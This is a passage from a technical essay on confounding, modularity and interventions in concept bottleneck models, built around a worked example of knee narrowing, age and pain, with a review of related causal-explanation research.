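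## Unmeasured common causes

An unmeasured common cause of a concept and the target can make the concept's explanation wrong about patients, even when the concept has accurate labels, a known scale and no leakage. The five views disagree about whether this is a flaw in the concept or only in the number the network produces for it.

### Old age, narrowing and pain

Suppose half of the patients are old (U = 1) and half are young (U = 0). Narrowing, C, has a probability of 0.8 in old patients and 0.2 in young ones. The probability of pain is

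0.1 + 0.6U + 0.2C

In a group of 1,000 patients, we would expect:

| | Patients | In pain | Share in pain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Old, with narrowing | 400 | 360 | 90% |
| Old, without narrowing | 100 | 70 | 70% |
| Young, with narrowing | 100 | 30 | 30% |
| Young, without narrowing | 400 | 40 | 10% |

The hospital trains a concept bottleneck model with perfect labels for narrowing, but nobody has recorded age. The head therefore learns the share of patients in pain with and without narrowing:

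- P(pain | C = 1) = (360 + 30)/500 = 0.78
- P(pain | C = 0) = (70 + 40)/500 = 0.22

The difference is 0.56. To find the effect on patients, we have to give everyone the same value of narrowing and leave their ages alone:

- P(pain | do(C = 1)) = ½ × 0.9 + ½ × 0.3 = 0.60
- P(pain | do(C = 0)) = ½ × 0.7 + ½ × 0.1 = 0.40

So the true effect is 0.20. The other 0.36 comes from older age, which raises the probability of pain by 0.6 and is 60 percentage points more common among patients with narrowing.

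Switching the unit from 1 to 0 lowers the network's output by exactly 0.56, but this figure overstates the effect of narrowing on a patient's pain. If a treatment restored the joint space of the 500 patients with narrowing, we would expect from the network that their rate of pain would fall from 78% to 22%. It would actually fall to 58%, because most of them would still be old.

More x-rays would not reveal the mistake. If narrowing had no effect and pain had a probability of 1/30 + (14/15)U, the hospital would observe the same 78% and 22%. Without assumptions about hidden causes, these data are compatible with any average effect between −0.22 and 0.78, because the hospital never observes how patients without narrowing would feel if they had it, or how patients with narrowing would feel without it.

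*Artificial intelligence and machine learning in pain research* describes a network much like this one, which learned to predict knee pain from x-rays, along with 19 radiological features, using 25,049 observations of 2,877 people. Participants were 45 to 79 years old, so age could easily play the same role there as it does here.

### Where the common cause acts

Age is a common cause of the concept and the target. A common cause can also link the concept to the rest of the image, or the concept's label to the setting where someone assigned it. These three kinds of common cause lead to different mistakes.

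If old age causes both joint narrowing and bone thinning, x-rays that show narrowing will tend to show thin bones too. A network that predicts pain from the whole image might respond to the thin bones, and a user who compares images with and without narrowing would then wrongly conclude that it responds to the narrowing. This mistake arises when the user wants to know which feature of the image drives the output. It doesn't arise when the user edits a concept unit directly, because the head receives only the concept units' values.

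Confounding can arise in many ways in medical images. The best-known example is in *Deep learning predicts hip fracture using confounding patient and healthcare variables* (Badgeley, Zech and colleagues, 2019). According to the review *Who Is the Surgeon Now*, performance on that task collapsed once the confounders were balanced. *SHORTKIT-ML* cites a case where the identity of the scanner predicted hip-fracture labels perfectly. A network's success at an absurd task is also a warning of confounding, but people may miss it. *Artificial stupidity or logimorphism?* describes a network that predicted from knee x-rays, with moderate accuracy, which patients avoid refried beans.

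*Detecting shortcut learning for fair medical AI using shortcut testing* varied the strength of such a correlation. In a set of chest x-rays, patients with fluid around the lungs were about three years older on average than those without. The researchers dropped some patients to widen the gap to 11.2 years, and networks trained on the remaining x-rays encoded age more strongly.

A common cause of the label and its context affects what the unit means. If radiologists who know a patient's age record joint narrowing more readily in old patients, the labels no longer describe the joint correctly, which is a problem even on the label view.

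### Changing the concept in the picture

*Explaining Classifiers with Causal Concept Effect (CaCE)* (Goyal, Feder and colleagues, 2019) addresses confounding between a concept and the rest of the image. Suppose cars and bicycles usually appear in the same photographs, but a bicycle classifier has learned to ignore the cars. Its output will still be higher on photographs with cars, so a method based on correlation will attribute an effect to the cars, even though editing them out would hardly change the output.

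They define the causal concept effect of a yes-or-no concept C on a classifier f as

CaCE(C, f) = E[f(I) | do(C = 1)] − E[f(I) | do(C = 0)]

where I is the image. Their causal graph runs from the concepts to the image and from the image to the output, and it allows hidden causes to link the concepts to one another. The effect also depends on the process that produces the images. Putting a car on a real street and pasting one into a photograph may give different answers.

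The classifier itself is easy to run on any image, so the hard part is obtaining images in which only one concept has changed. Goyal and colleagues first used data where they could do this exactly:

- Pictures of a single bar, where the class is its orientation and the concept is its colour.
- Handwritten digits in different colours.
- Photographs of bathrooms and showers, with the same object pasted into some of them.

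They made each concept more common in one class than in another and trained a classifier. Most real photographs can't be edited exactly to change a concept, so they also trained a conditional variational autoencoder, a network that generates an image from a class, a concept value and a random code. It can generate pairs of images with the same class and code but different concept values. The average difference in the classifier's output between the two images in each pair estimates the concept's effect.

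The table compares this estimate with two measures based on correlation. The "plain comparison" is the average output on images with the concept minus the average on images without it. TCAV, an earlier method, measures how the output responds when the network's internal activations move in a direction associated with the concept. The last two rows are for a classifier that labels celebrities as men or women, and their "true" effects are approximations from another image generator.

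| Images | Frequency of the concept in the two classes | True effect | Generated pairs | Plain comparison | TCAV |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bars, colour | 60% and 40% | 0.00 | 0.02 | 0.21 | 0.76 |
| Bars, colour | 99% and 1% | 0.58 | 0.59 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Rooms, pasted object | 60% and 40% | 0.13 | 0.15 | 0.23 | 0.72 |
| Rooms, pasted object | 99% and 1% | 0.69 | 0.65 | 0.84 | 1.00 |
| Faces, blonde hair | 60% and 40% | 0.05 | 0.06 | 0.15 | 0.76 |
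| Faces, blonde hair | 99% and 1% | 0.52 | 0.59 | 0.75 | 1.00 |

The classifier does not use colour, but if it gets nearly every bar right, its average output still differs between red and green bars by about 60% minus 40%, which explains the 0.21 in the first row. The TCAV scores look even worse, but they measure how consistently the output responds rather than how much it changes, so the plain comparison is fairer.

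In the most biased dataset of coloured digits, the generated pairs gave an estimate of 0.097, close to the true effect of 0.094. The plain comparison gave 0.154. A variant that regenerates a real image with the concept flipped was less reliable. For one set of bars, it gave 0.04 when the true effect was 0.39.

The generator can itself learn the confounding, for example by adding cars whenever someone asks for bicycles. Goyal and colleagues must assume that this isn't a serious problem, and they acknowledge that no statistical test can confirm it. They suggest two checks instead. A random dummy concept should have almost no effect, and on the digits its effect was 0.003. The class itself should have a large effect, and it scored 0.152 out of a possible 0.2. An estimate that fails either check is probably wrong, but one that passes both could still be wrong.

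Even a perfect estimate of the causal concept effect would be a claim about the network, not about patients. In the knee example, retouching an x-ray to remove the narrowing lowers the bottleneck model's output by 0.56, the same as editing its unit. An ordinary network that uses the whole x-ray and can tell from the bones whether a patient is old would learn the formula 0.1 + 0.6U + 0.2C. The same retouching would lower its output by 0.20, which matches the effect on patients. The bottleneck model's explanation is less accurate about patients because the bottleneck discards the evidence of age. But we know that 0.20 is right only because we made up the example. If a confounder did not show up in the x-ray, both networks would be wrong about the effect on patients.

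Later work has extended the idea to concepts that affect other concepts. *A Framework for Causal Concept-based Model Explanations* (2025) examines do(Young = 0) on photographs of faces. It generates several older versions of a person and averages over whether they have glasses or grey hair. Toker, Calderon and colleagues (2026), in *LIBERTy*, test explanations of language models on texts about topics such as disease detection and job applications. They write a structural causal model of how each text comes about, change a concept, let the change spread through the causal model, and have a language model write the resulting text. This gives them known effects to compare the explanations with, and they find substantial room for improvement in current explanation methods.

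### Using the target as an instrument

In *Debiasing Concept-based Explanations with Causal Analysis*, Bahadori and Heckerman (2021) study confounding between labels and their context. They examined photographs of birds for which annotators had recorded 312 concepts and how certain they were. If context had no influence, the species should usually predict these labels well. Yet 112 of the concepts were easier to predict from the photograph than from the species, and the ten with the largest gaps all concerned colour. In one photograph, for example, the annotator was certain that a pelagic cormorant had a green back, apparently because of the colour of the scene and its reflections.

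Their assumed causal graph starts with the target. A bird's species y produces its true concepts d, and these help to produce the image x. A hidden variable u, such as the lighting, affects both the image and the recorded concept labels c:

- d = f₁(y) + noise
- c = d + h(u)
- x = f₂(u, d) + f₃(y) + noise

They also assume that u is independent of y, so the species can serve as an instrument for the relation between concepts and images. Averaging the labels within each species gives

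E[c | y] = f₁(y) + a constant

The influence of the lighting is now the same for every species, and subtracting the overall average removes it. The method has two regression stages, followed by the usual prediction head:

- Predict the concept labels from the species, which here means taking the average label for each species.
- Train the extractor to predict those averages from the image, in place of the original labels.
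- Train the head to predict the species from the extractor's output.

In a simulation that followed the assumed equations, this brought the estimated concepts closer to the true ones, while the ordinary method's error did not disappear with more data. On the bird photographs, the correct species was among the model's top five guesses 49.3% of the time, up from 39.5%. The average rank correlation between concept predictions from the image and from the species rose from 0.406 to 0.508. Annotators had been unable to judge several of the ivory gull's colours, which were recorded as 0.5, and the new extractor gave "green back" a value of 0.08.

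Bahadori and Heckerman also deleted the concepts that each method ranked as least important and retrained the head. The debiased model did better throughout, relative to its starting accuracy, which suggests its ranking was more useful.

The correlation is weaker evidence than it seems, because the method trains the extractor to reproduce the species averages. This training also explains at least part of the gain in accuracy. A list of 312 averages almost uniquely identifies a species, so the extractor learns to recognise species and output their typical features. If males and females of a species have different colours, it will tend to give both the same intermediate value. That value describes an individual bird poorly, even if it helps to identify the species.

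The instrument assumption also fails if the hidden variable is related to the target. Even with birds this is a risk, since seabirds appear against water more often than woodpeckers do. In the knee example it fails completely, because age affects pain, and pain does not cause narrowing in the first place. The average narrowing label is 0.78 for patients in pain and 0.22 for the rest. An extractor trained on these averages therefore learns

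0.22 + 0.56 × P(pain | x-ray)

This "narrowing" unit is a rescaled pain predictor. The head has to undo the scaling, so its slope is 1/0.56, or about 1.8, which is nine times the true effect of narrowing and larger than any possible change in a probability. Bahadori and Heckerman designed the method to explain predictions, not to estimate effects on patients, but the example shows how wrong its estimates can be when someone applies it to the wrong causal graph.

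### What it takes to find the effect

If the hospital measures age, it can compare patients of the same age. The difference is 0.20 among both the old and the young, so the average is also 0.20. A concept bottleneck model would report the same figure if age were one of its concepts. But the hospital must measure every important common cause, and it can't tell from the data whether it has. De Felice, Casanova Flores and colleagues (2025), in *Causally Reliable Concept Bottleneck Models*, arrange the concepts according to a model of real-world causes. This should help with confounding by age if the model includes age, but it can't adjust for a variable that nobody thought to include.

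Often only a proxy for the common cause is available. Suppose the hospital doesn't know its patients' ages but knows who wears reading glasses. Suppose also that 90% of old patients wear them, compared with 10% of young ones. Adjusting for glasses as if they were age gives an effect of 0.37, which leaves nearly half of the original error.

If the hospital knows that 90% of old patients and 10% of young patients wear glasses, it can correct for the error in using glasses to indicate age. Among patients with narrowing, 74% wear glasses, so 80% must be old, because 0.9 × 0.8 + 0.1 × 0.2 = 0.74. Applying the same reasoning to the patients in pain gives the rate of pain at each age and therefore the true effect.

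*Transferring Causal Effects using Proxies* (Iglesias-Alonso, Schur and colleagues, 2025) shows how to proceed without knowing the proxy's error rates if there are data from several populations. For example, 80% of patients might be old at one hospital and 20% at another. Nobody knows these shares, but age, narrowing, glasses and pain are related in the same way at both hospitals.

| | With narrowing: glasses | With narrowing: pain | Without narrowing: glasses | Without narrowing: pain |
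|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hospital A | 85% | 86% | 50% | 40% |
| Hospital B | 50% | 60% | 15% | 14% |

In the region, 50% of people wear glasses. Hospital B's patients with narrowing have the same share, so they must have the same mix of ages as the region, and 60% of them are in pain. Hospital A's patients without narrowing also match the region, and 40% of them are in pain. The difference is 0.20, and calculating it doesn't require measuring age or knowing how accurately glasses indicate it. If no group matched exactly, the hospitals could plot the rate of pain against the share wearing glasses, draw one line through the two hospitals' patients with narrowing and another through those without, and read off each line's rate of pain at 50%.

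The general formula does the same with matrices:

P(y | do(x)) = P(y | E, x) · P(W | E, x)† · Q(W)

Here E is the source population, W is the proxy, Q(W) is its distribution in the target population, and † is a pseudoinverse. The rank of the matrix P(W | E, x) must be at least the number of values the hidden confounder can take. Two hospitals with the same mix of ages would not meet this condition, and Iglesias-Alonso and colleagues show by counterexample that the effect then generally cannot be determined. The method also requires that the populations differ in permitted ways, and that glasses depend on age but not on narrowing. With a second proxy, a single population can sometimes be enough.

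An instrument removes the need to measure age or a proxy for it. Suppose the hospital randomly offers some patients the cartilage injection, and the offer reduces the share with narrowing from 50% to 30%. Overall pain falls from 50% to 46%. Dividing the 4-point fall in pain by the 20-point fall in narrowing gives an estimated effect of 0.20. Like any instrument, the offer must affect pain only through narrowing. If narrowing affects some patients more than others, the estimate mainly describes patients whose narrowing changed because of the offer.

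Another approach uses a measured step between the treatment and the outcome, such as inflammation between narrowing and pain. This approach normally requires that the hidden cause not affect the step directly. *Proximal Identification and Estimation in Front-Door Causal Structures with Unobserved Confounding* (2026) uses proxies for cases where the hidden cause does affect it directly.

A randomised trial gives the effect of the injection itself under weaker assumptions, but it may be expensive, slow or unethical. Editing x-rays is much cheaper but can only show how a network responds. In *RoentMod*, adding signs of one disease to normal chest x-rays often raised existing networks' predictions for other diseases. This is good evidence that those networks confuse diseases, provided the edits didn't also add signs of the other diseases.

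### Hidden common causes among recovered variables

On the recovery view, a hidden common cause can prevent a method from finding the concept at all. Suppose age affects both narrowing and spurs, and the hospital has only unlabelled x-rays. The theorems described earlier relied on each treatment changing one mechanism, so that everything else cancelled out when researchers compared two environments. Here, a treatment that resets narrowing also changes the correlation between narrowing and spurs, because narrowing is no longer evidence of the patient's age. The comparison with untreated patients therefore involves both variables.

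Li, Pan and Bareinboim (2024), in *Disentangled Representation Learning in Non-Markovian Causal Systems*, describe their work as the first on recovering causal variables to allow such hidden causes. One of their results has a simple version for the knee. Suppose two different treatments both reset narrowing at random, regardless of age, but to different distributions q₁ and q₂. Then

log p₁(x) − log p₂(x) = log q₁(narrowing) − log q₂(narrowing)

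Age has the same hidden effect on spurs in both groups of treated patients, so the effect cancels. In a simulation with four variables, two of which shared a hidden cause, two such interventions on one of them were enough to separate it from the other three.

This result requires strong assumptions. Researchers must know the causal graph of the hidden variables, including which pairs share a hidden cause, and must know which variables each intervention targets. The mixing function must be invertible, and the hidden causes may affect the image only through the variables in the graph. If age also thins the bones, for example, the hospital must add bone density to the graph.

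In *Identifying Dependent Components from Multi-domain Linear Mixtures*, Xu, Parkkonen and colleagues (2026) assume no particular causal structure and allow the hidden variables to depend on one another in any way. Each variable's scale can change between environments, but the dependence and the linear mixing function stay the same. If the scales vary enough, the covariances of the data determine the variables up to order, scale and, in general, a sign that may differ between environments. The theorem requires 5 suitable environments for two variables and 715 for ten, although the researchers say that far fewer are often enough in practice.

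Matthes, Han and Shen (2025), in *Mechanistic Independence*, look instead at how each hidden factor acts on the observed data, which doesn't change when factors become correlated. *Unsupervised Disentanglement Without Compromises* (2026) suggests a structural assumption about the distribution of the factors. *C-Disentanglement* (2023) uses labels for the confounder, which again requires measuring age. There is less experimental evidence for these cases because standard benchmarks, as Joshi and colleagues note, draw each factor independently.

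Even perfect recovery of this kind would only establish which variables the x-rays contain. If narrowing and spurs are correlated, age might affect both, or narrowing might cause spurs. *Causal Discovery for Linear Models with Latent Confounding* (Xu, Hyvärinen and Magliacane, 2026) addresses how to find causal relations among variables that researchers have already measured. Its method assumes that effects are linear and stay the same across environments while the noise changes. A hidden common cause makes the noise terms of two variables dependent, and the method has to recover those dependent terms first.

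Suppose narrowing is known to affect pain, and each unit adds b points to a pain score. If we subtract b × narrowing from the score at each hospital, the leftover pain may still correlate with narrowing because of age. Suppose this correlation is 0.5 at both hospitals, b is 1, and leftover pain has a variance of 1 at both, but narrowing has a variance of 1 at the first and 4 at the second. Ordinary regressions then give slopes of 1.5 and 1.25, both too high. But only b = 1 makes the leftover correlation the same at both hospitals, so we can determine the effect from the two together without measuring age.

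This reveals a lot about an effect with an unmeasured confounder, and a concept layer with accurate units could supply the measurements. But the calculation assumes that the correlation stays the same. If the second hospital had older patients, or a different link between age and pain, the calculation would give a wrong answer with no obvious warning. The general method accepts several other kinds of change in the noise, each with its own assumptions. It can also miss a hidden common cause whose influences cancel in the noise, although it still finds all the direct effects correctly.

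### Whether age disqualifies narrowing

On the network view, nothing is wrong with 0.56, because age is irrelevant to a question about the network's head. Defenders of the label view can agree that the unit represents narrowing if age affected only the joint and not the radiologist's judgement. Both views seem right about the concept, but neither supports telling a patient that treating the narrowing would lower the chance of pain by 56 percentage points.

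The recovery view used to be the strictest because its theorems did not cover hidden common causes. Under newer results, a confounded variable can be recovered, but this requires more knowledge of the graph or of how the environments differ. On the real-actions view, the effect of narrowing on pain is not a definite quantity until the hospital names the relevant action. If that action is the injection, age matters mainly because the patients doctors choose to inject may differ in age from those they don't, and a trial can prevent that.

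The one-question view is the most useful here, because an unmeasured common cause can invalidate one estimate without disqualifying the concept for other questions. Suppose the hospital wants to know the effect of exercise on pain, and age influences exercise only by narrowing the joint. Comparing patients with the same narrowing then removes the confounding by age, even though age is unmeasured. Narrowing is therefore a good variable to adjust for in that study, although 0.56 is still a bad estimate of narrowing's own effect.

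The hospital should first decide whether its claim is about the unit, the picture or the patient. Editing the unit settles a claim about the unit, and carefully edited x-rays can settle one about the picture. For a claim about the patient, the best evidence is a randomised trial of a named treatment. If a trial is impossible, the hospital can measure the most likely common causes and see how much the estimate changes when it adjusts for them. A fall from 0.56 to 0.20 after adjusting for age would be a clear warning of confounding, but even if the estimate didn't change, an unmeasured common cause could still be biasing it. The hospital can also check an outcome that the knee should not affect. If narrowing in the knee predicted wrist pain almost as well as knee pain, the most likely explanation would be a common cause such as age.

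## Changing one concept at a time

Even if the hospital had measured age and every other common cause, it could ask about the effect of narrowing alone only if narrowing can change while the rest of the knee works as before. Philosophers call this assumption modularity, and they disagree about whether every causal system satisfies it. A simpler problem with concept layers is that some concepts are linked by definition, so they can't change separately.

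### One factor for each mechanism

For the knee model with age (A), narrowing (J), spurs (B) and pain (Y), the causal graph lets us write the distribution as a product with one factor for each mechanism:

P(A, J, B, Y) = P(A) · P(J | A) · P(B | A, J) · P(Y | J, B)

The intervention do(J = 0) deletes the factor for J and puts J = 0 into the others:

P(A) · P(B | A, J = 0) · P(Y | J = 0, B)

Modularity is the assumption that any one variable could change while all the others stay the same.

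Only some ways of writing a distribution as a product have this property. Let C₁ be narrowing and C₂ be spurs, and suppose for now that narrowing causes spurs and that nothing else links them. Half of the patients have narrowing. Of those, 90% have spurs, compared with 30% of the rest. We can correctly write the distribution as either P(C₁)·P(C₂ | C₁) or P(C₂)·P(C₁ | C₂). But if something made spurs grow in every patient, the share with narrowing would stay at 0.5, so the factor P(C₁ = 1 | C₂ = 1) would fall from 0.75 to 0.5.

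*Independence, invariance and the causal Markov condition* (Hausman and Woodward, 1999) defends the rule that a variable, given its direct causes, is independent of everything it does not affect. This rule is what allows the product with one factor per mechanism. Hausman and Woodward argue that it is implicit in the idea that we can use causes to manipulate their effects. Roughly, once we hold the direct causes of narrowing fixed, anything that still makes narrowing vary acts like an intervention on it. If narrowing doesn't cause hip pain, this remaining variation should be unrelated to hip pain.

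*Modularity* is also the premise that critics attacked. *Comment on Hausman & Woodward on the causal Markov condition* (2006) objects that the argument is invalid as it stands and that its conclusion is weaker than the rule. One problem is that the premise compares variables two at a time. If we toss two fair coins and record whether they match, the result is independent of each coin taken alone, but the two coins together determine it. Reformulating the premise makes the argument valid, though perhaps without adding much insight.

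### The toaster and the placebo

Cartwright (2001), in *Modularity*, argues that many ordinary causal systems are not modular. She distinguishes two meanings of the word. The first is that another system is possible in which the law for a single variable is different and all the other laws are the same. The second is that each effect in the existing system has a private cause, which can move it through its whole range without affecting anything else. A structural causal model needs only the first kind of modularity. Cartwright sees no reason to assume that such an alternative system is always possible, but her examples concern private causes.

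Her main example is a toaster. When the bread is done, a lever moves forward, which pushes up the rack and breaks the circuit. The lever is bolted to the rack, so the rack has no private cause, meaning one that moves only the rack. Yet the lever clearly causes the rack to move. If causation required private causes, it would be impossible to build a bomb that nobody can defuse, or a working device sealed in a vacuum where any tampering affects every part at once.

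According to Cartwright, Hausman answers that the lever is never the complete cause. The rack also moves because of the bolts, which have nothing to do with the circuit, so they could be the private cause. Cartwright replies that the bolts are part of what makes the machine this kind of toaster, and that they do not vary in a working one. Pearl defends modularity by arguing that without it, the question "what would happen if this variable were different?" is ambiguous. Cartwright answers that any rule that always gives a definite yes or no would remove the ambiguity, so Pearl's argument gives no reason to prefer his rule to the others.

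Someone could still unbolt the rack and push it up by hand, which would show that its mechanism is replaceable. Cartwright would presumably reply that an unbolted toaster is a different machine. That reply seems weaker for knees, because surgeons routinely alter knees and want to know the effects.

In *Modularity and the Causal Markov Condition*, Hausman and Woodward (2004) accept that Cartwright exposed gaps in their argument and reconstruct it, though they remain unpersuaded by some of her criticisms. The dispute is partly about what counts as causation, and a hospital does not have to settle it. Cartwright's more useful point is that researchers can measure a variable's effect even when it has no private cause, provided they can subtract the influences that reach the outcome by other routes.

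Placebo-controlled trials already work this way. Suppose a drug injection restores 2 mm of joint space and lowers a pain score by 1.4 points, while a salt water injection lowers it by 0.4. The needle and the attention account for 0.4 points, so the other 1.0 comes from the 2 mm, or 0.5 points per millimetre. This estimate doesn't require a way to restore joint space without a needle. The subtraction fails if the drug also shrinks the bone spurs, because the remaining 1.0 points would then include the effect of smaller spurs.

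It also seems too strict to require that every concept in the layer have a mechanism that can be changed on its own, since that would rule out any model that includes age. A claim about do(J = 0) requires that the mechanism for narrowing can be replaced while the mechanisms for whatever narrowing affects stay the same. Treatments that change several mechanisms at once can help estimate the effect, as in the theorems on environments with several targets.

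### Concepts tied together by their meaning

Some concepts can't be changed one at a time, even in principle. Suppose a concept list contains "no spurs", "small spurs" and "large spurs" as separate yes-or-no concepts. Exactly one of them is true of each patient, so only three of the eight combinations are possible. If a user switches on "large spurs" for a patient with small ones and leaves the other units alone, the layer represents a knee whose spurs are both small and large.

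The solution is to use one variable with three values. *Causal Neural Probabilistic Circuits* (Chen and Zhao, 2026) does this throughout. It uses a single colour attribute instead of the separate "is red" and "is yellow" concepts found in most concept bottleneck models, so setting colour to yellow also makes it not red.

Concepts that contain other concepts are harder to spot. If a list includes "spurs" and "large spurs", removing all the spurs always removes the large ones because large spurs are spurs, though the result can look like a very strong causal effect. *Stochastic Concept Bottleneck Models* (Vandenhirtz, Laguna and colleagues, 2024) gives a similar example, in which telling the model that a bird's primary colour is yellow should raise the probability of a yellow belly. That is correct, but the primary colour summarises the colours of the bird's parts, so nobody could change it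 without changing some of them. Total cholesterol had the same problem. It is usually safer to keep the parts as concepts and calculate the whole from them.

Finally, the target may be defined in terms of the concepts. Researchers often build their test data this way because it gives them a correct answer to compare with:

- Chen and Zhao use the sum of two handwritten digits as a target. For photographs of celebrities, the target is simply which of the 32 combinations of five attributes a face has.
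- De Felice and colleagues add a "qualified" label to celebrity photographs, for an imaginary job with a biased hiring manager. A person is qualified if they are attractive, or if they wear both lipstick and heavy makeup.

A structural causal model can include such a variable as a final step, for example "sum := first digit + second digit". Changing a digit then changes the sum correctly, but setting the sum to 12 while leaving both digits unchanged makes no sense.

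### The osteoarthritis grade

The severity grade that Koh and colleagues' model predicts from knee x-rays is partly a defined variable of this kind. On the standard Kellgren-Lawrence scale, a knee with definite spurs and at most possible narrowing is grade 2, and grade 3 also requires definite narrowing. So if a grade 3 knee lost its narrowing, it would no longer meet the criteria for grade 3. This follows from how the grades are defined, so no trial could contradict it.

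The drop in the model's error after two corrections is good evidence that the head learned something like the scoring rule. It provides almost no evidence about the disease, because a head that had learned the rule would improve in the same way even if narrowing had no medical consequences.

Whether narrowing causes the grade depends on what "grade" refers to. If it is the number a radiologist writes down, narrowing does cause it, and the mechanism is modular because the hospital could retrain its radiologists to score differently without changing any patient's knee. If the grade is a description of the knee, narrowing is part of its definition. If people treat the grade as a measure of an underlying disease that wears down cartilage and produces spurs, the disease causes the narrowing, and a treatment that only widened the joint space would improve the grade without affecting the disease.

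Defined variables cause even more confusion when they are concepts themselves. Suppose a model predicts pain, and its concepts are narrowing J, spurs B and a severity score S = J + B. These three heads give the same prediction for every patient who could ever exist:

| Head | Change in predicted pain if a user raises only J by 1 |
|---|---|
| 2J + 3B | +2 |
| 2S + B | 0 |
| 3S − J | −1 |

A user who edits the narrowing unit could therefore conclude that narrowing increases pain, has no effect or relieves it. In the earlier example of two heads that fitted the same data, an x-ray with narrowing but no spurs would have shown which head was right. No x-ray can show which conclusion is right here, because J can't change while S and B stay the same. The hospital has to drop the severity score from the list or recompute it whenever someone edits a concept.

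### Correcting a concept and changing it

So far "setting a concept" has meant changing it, but users of concept bottleneck models mostly set a concept to correct a mistake. The literature on these models calls both operations interventions, although the right answer can differ between them.

In the earlier example, half the patients have narrowing, and spurs appear in 90% of those patients and 30% of the rest. If one patient's x-ray is too blurred to show anything, a well-trained extractor outputs the overall rates, 0.5 for narrowing and 0.6 for spurs. The table shows what happens to one concept when a user sets the other.

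| Setting | Standard bottleneck | Correlation-based update | Causal intervention |
|---|---|---|---|
| Spurs = 1: probability of narrowing | 0.5 | 0.75 | 0.5 |
| Narrowing = 1: probability of spurs | 0.6 | 0.9 | 0.9 |

Suppose 100 patients have equally blurred x-rays. Of the 50 with narrowing, 45 have spurs, and of the other 50, 15 do. If a radiologist finds a better image of one patient and reports spurs, that patient is one of the 60 with spurs, 45 of whom have narrowing, so the probability of narrowing is 45/60 = 0.75. If an experimenter instead made spurs grow in all 100 patients' knees, 50 patients would still have narrowing, so the probability would be 0.5.

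When a radiologist reports spurs in a knee that no one has altered, the spurs are evidence of their cause. If an experimenter produced the spurs, they are not evidence about narrowing, so 0.75 is right for a correction and wrong for an intervention. A standard bottleneck model gets the intervention right in the first row only because it never updates any other concept, which also makes it wrong for a correction in both rows.

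When the user sets narrowing, a correction and an intervention both give 0.9, because in this example the only link between the two concepts runs from narrowing to spurs. If the concepts also had a common cause, the two results would differ here too. In the earlier example with age, 78% of patients with narrowing were in pain, but only 60% would have been if everyone had narrowing. A doctor who learns that a patient has narrowing should use 78%, since that patient is probably old.

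### Updates from correlations

Stochastic concept bottleneck models use the correlation-based update. For each input, the extractor predicts a score for every concept (the log-odds that the concept is present), and also how uncertain the scores are and how they vary together. Together these give a multivariate normal distribution with mean μ and covariance matrix Σ. When a user sets the scores of some concepts S to new values η′, the mean scores of the remaining concepts R become

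μ_R + Σ_RS · Σ_SS⁻¹ · (η′_S − μ_S)

Suppose narrowing and spurs both have a mean score of 0 and a variance of 1, with a covariance of 0.6. If a user raises the score for spurs to 2, the mean score for narrowing rises to 0.6 × 2 = 1.2, which corresponds to a probability of about 0.77. Raising the score for narrowing to 2 would likewise raise the mean score for spurs to 1.2. The formula doesn't encode a causal direction, so the method needs no causal graph and avoids errors from a wrong one.

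The usual new score for a concept marked "present" is the 95th percentile, which can be lower than the model's own score. Suppose the 95th percentile is 2 and the model has given spurs a score of 3. A user who confirms that there are spurs would then lower the score for spurs by 1 and the score for narrowing by 0.6. Vandenhirtz and colleagues therefore require the new score to move in the direction of the correction, and they limit the change to what is plausible under the model.

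They tested the method on the bird photographs and on CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs for which two other AI models supplied 143 concepts and their labels. Before corrections, their model identified 69.9% of the birds, compared with 67.7% for a standard bottleneck that passes only zeros and ones to its head. On CIFAR-10, the figures were 71.7% and 69.7%. As users corrected concepts, its accuracy rose considerably faster than the standard model's, especially after the first few corrections. An older method that predicts the concepts one after another also captures their correlations, but it took 14 times as long to run and matched the new model's accuracy only when users had corrected nearly every concept.

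*Residual Stochastic Concept Bottleneck Models* (Marcou, Espinosa Zarlenga and colleagues, 2026) extends the update to unnamed units that carry information missing from the concept list, so correcting "spurs" can change these units as well. This is sensible for a correction, because the unnamed units may hold related evidence. But it makes the effect of the "spurs" unit harder to explain, since part of the change in the output passes through units that nobody can interpret.

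The correlations may not hold in a new hospital. If spurs and narrowing go together mainly because both are common in old patients, a clinic for young athletes will have a different correlation, and 0.75 will be wrong there even for a correction. This is the best reason to prefer a model with causal mechanisms, which may be more stable than correlations.

### Updates along a learned causal graph

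When a user sets a concept in De Felice and colleagues' causally reliable concept bottleneck model, the model recomputes the concept's effects and leaves its causes unchanged. An extractor produces a separate vector for each concept from the image. The model predicts concepts with no causes in the graph directly from their vectors. It computes every other variable as a weighted sum of its direct causes, and a small network calculates the weights from that variable's own vector.

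To build the graph, a search algorithm first looks for graphs that fit the concept labels. The labels often leave the direction of an arrow open, as we saw with narrowing and spurs. For each undecided pair, a language model is then used to choose, based on relevant documents, which concept affects the other or whether neither does. Each query is run ten times, and the most common answer is kept.

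They tested this on published networks whose true graphs are known. The table gives the number of wrong edges, including missing and undirected edges. The "standard bottleneck" column is for a graph in which every concept directly causes the target and nothing else.

| Network | True edges | Standard bottleneck | Search only | Search and language model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Asia (lung disease) | 8 | 11 | 3 | 1 |
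| Sachs (proteins in cells) | 17 | 23 | 17 | 7 |
| Insurance (car insurance) | 52 | 74 | 19 | 18 |
| Alarm (patient monitoring) | 46 | 78 | 13 | 10 |
| Hailfinder (hail forecasts) | 66 | 117 | 22 | 22 |

For the protein network, the scoring system implies that the search found all 17 connections but none of their directions. The language model got ten of the directions right, which more data of the same kind could not have done. However, the documents it received for this network seem to have included the paper that first published it. Without documents, 12 edges were wrong instead of 7, and a hospital with a new question may have no such paper. The language model also needed the search, because on its own it made 351 mistakes on the insurance network.

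The resulting models were about as accurate as ordinary ones, but they did better when users set concepts to their true values from the top of the graph downwards, because each correction also improved the concepts below it. In another test, every odd digit was green in the training images, but the even digits were green in the test images. The language model deleted the arrow from colour to oddness. All the models still misread the test images, but after a user supplied the correct digit, the model using the edited graph was right about oddness around 90% of the time, the largest improvement of any model.

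De Felice and colleagues used the imaginary hiring manager to test fairness. They fixed "qualified" and measured how much "attractive" still affected the decision to hire. The remaining effect was 0% in their model and 21.9% in a standard bottleneck with a linear head. The 0% follows from the model's design, as in the blocking test for causal concept graph models. The test makes sense if "qualified" is the manager's verdict, because someone could overrule the manager. It doesn't if "qualified" describes the person, because attractive people are qualified by definition in this example, so nobody can make an attractive person unqualified.

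### When the graph is wrong

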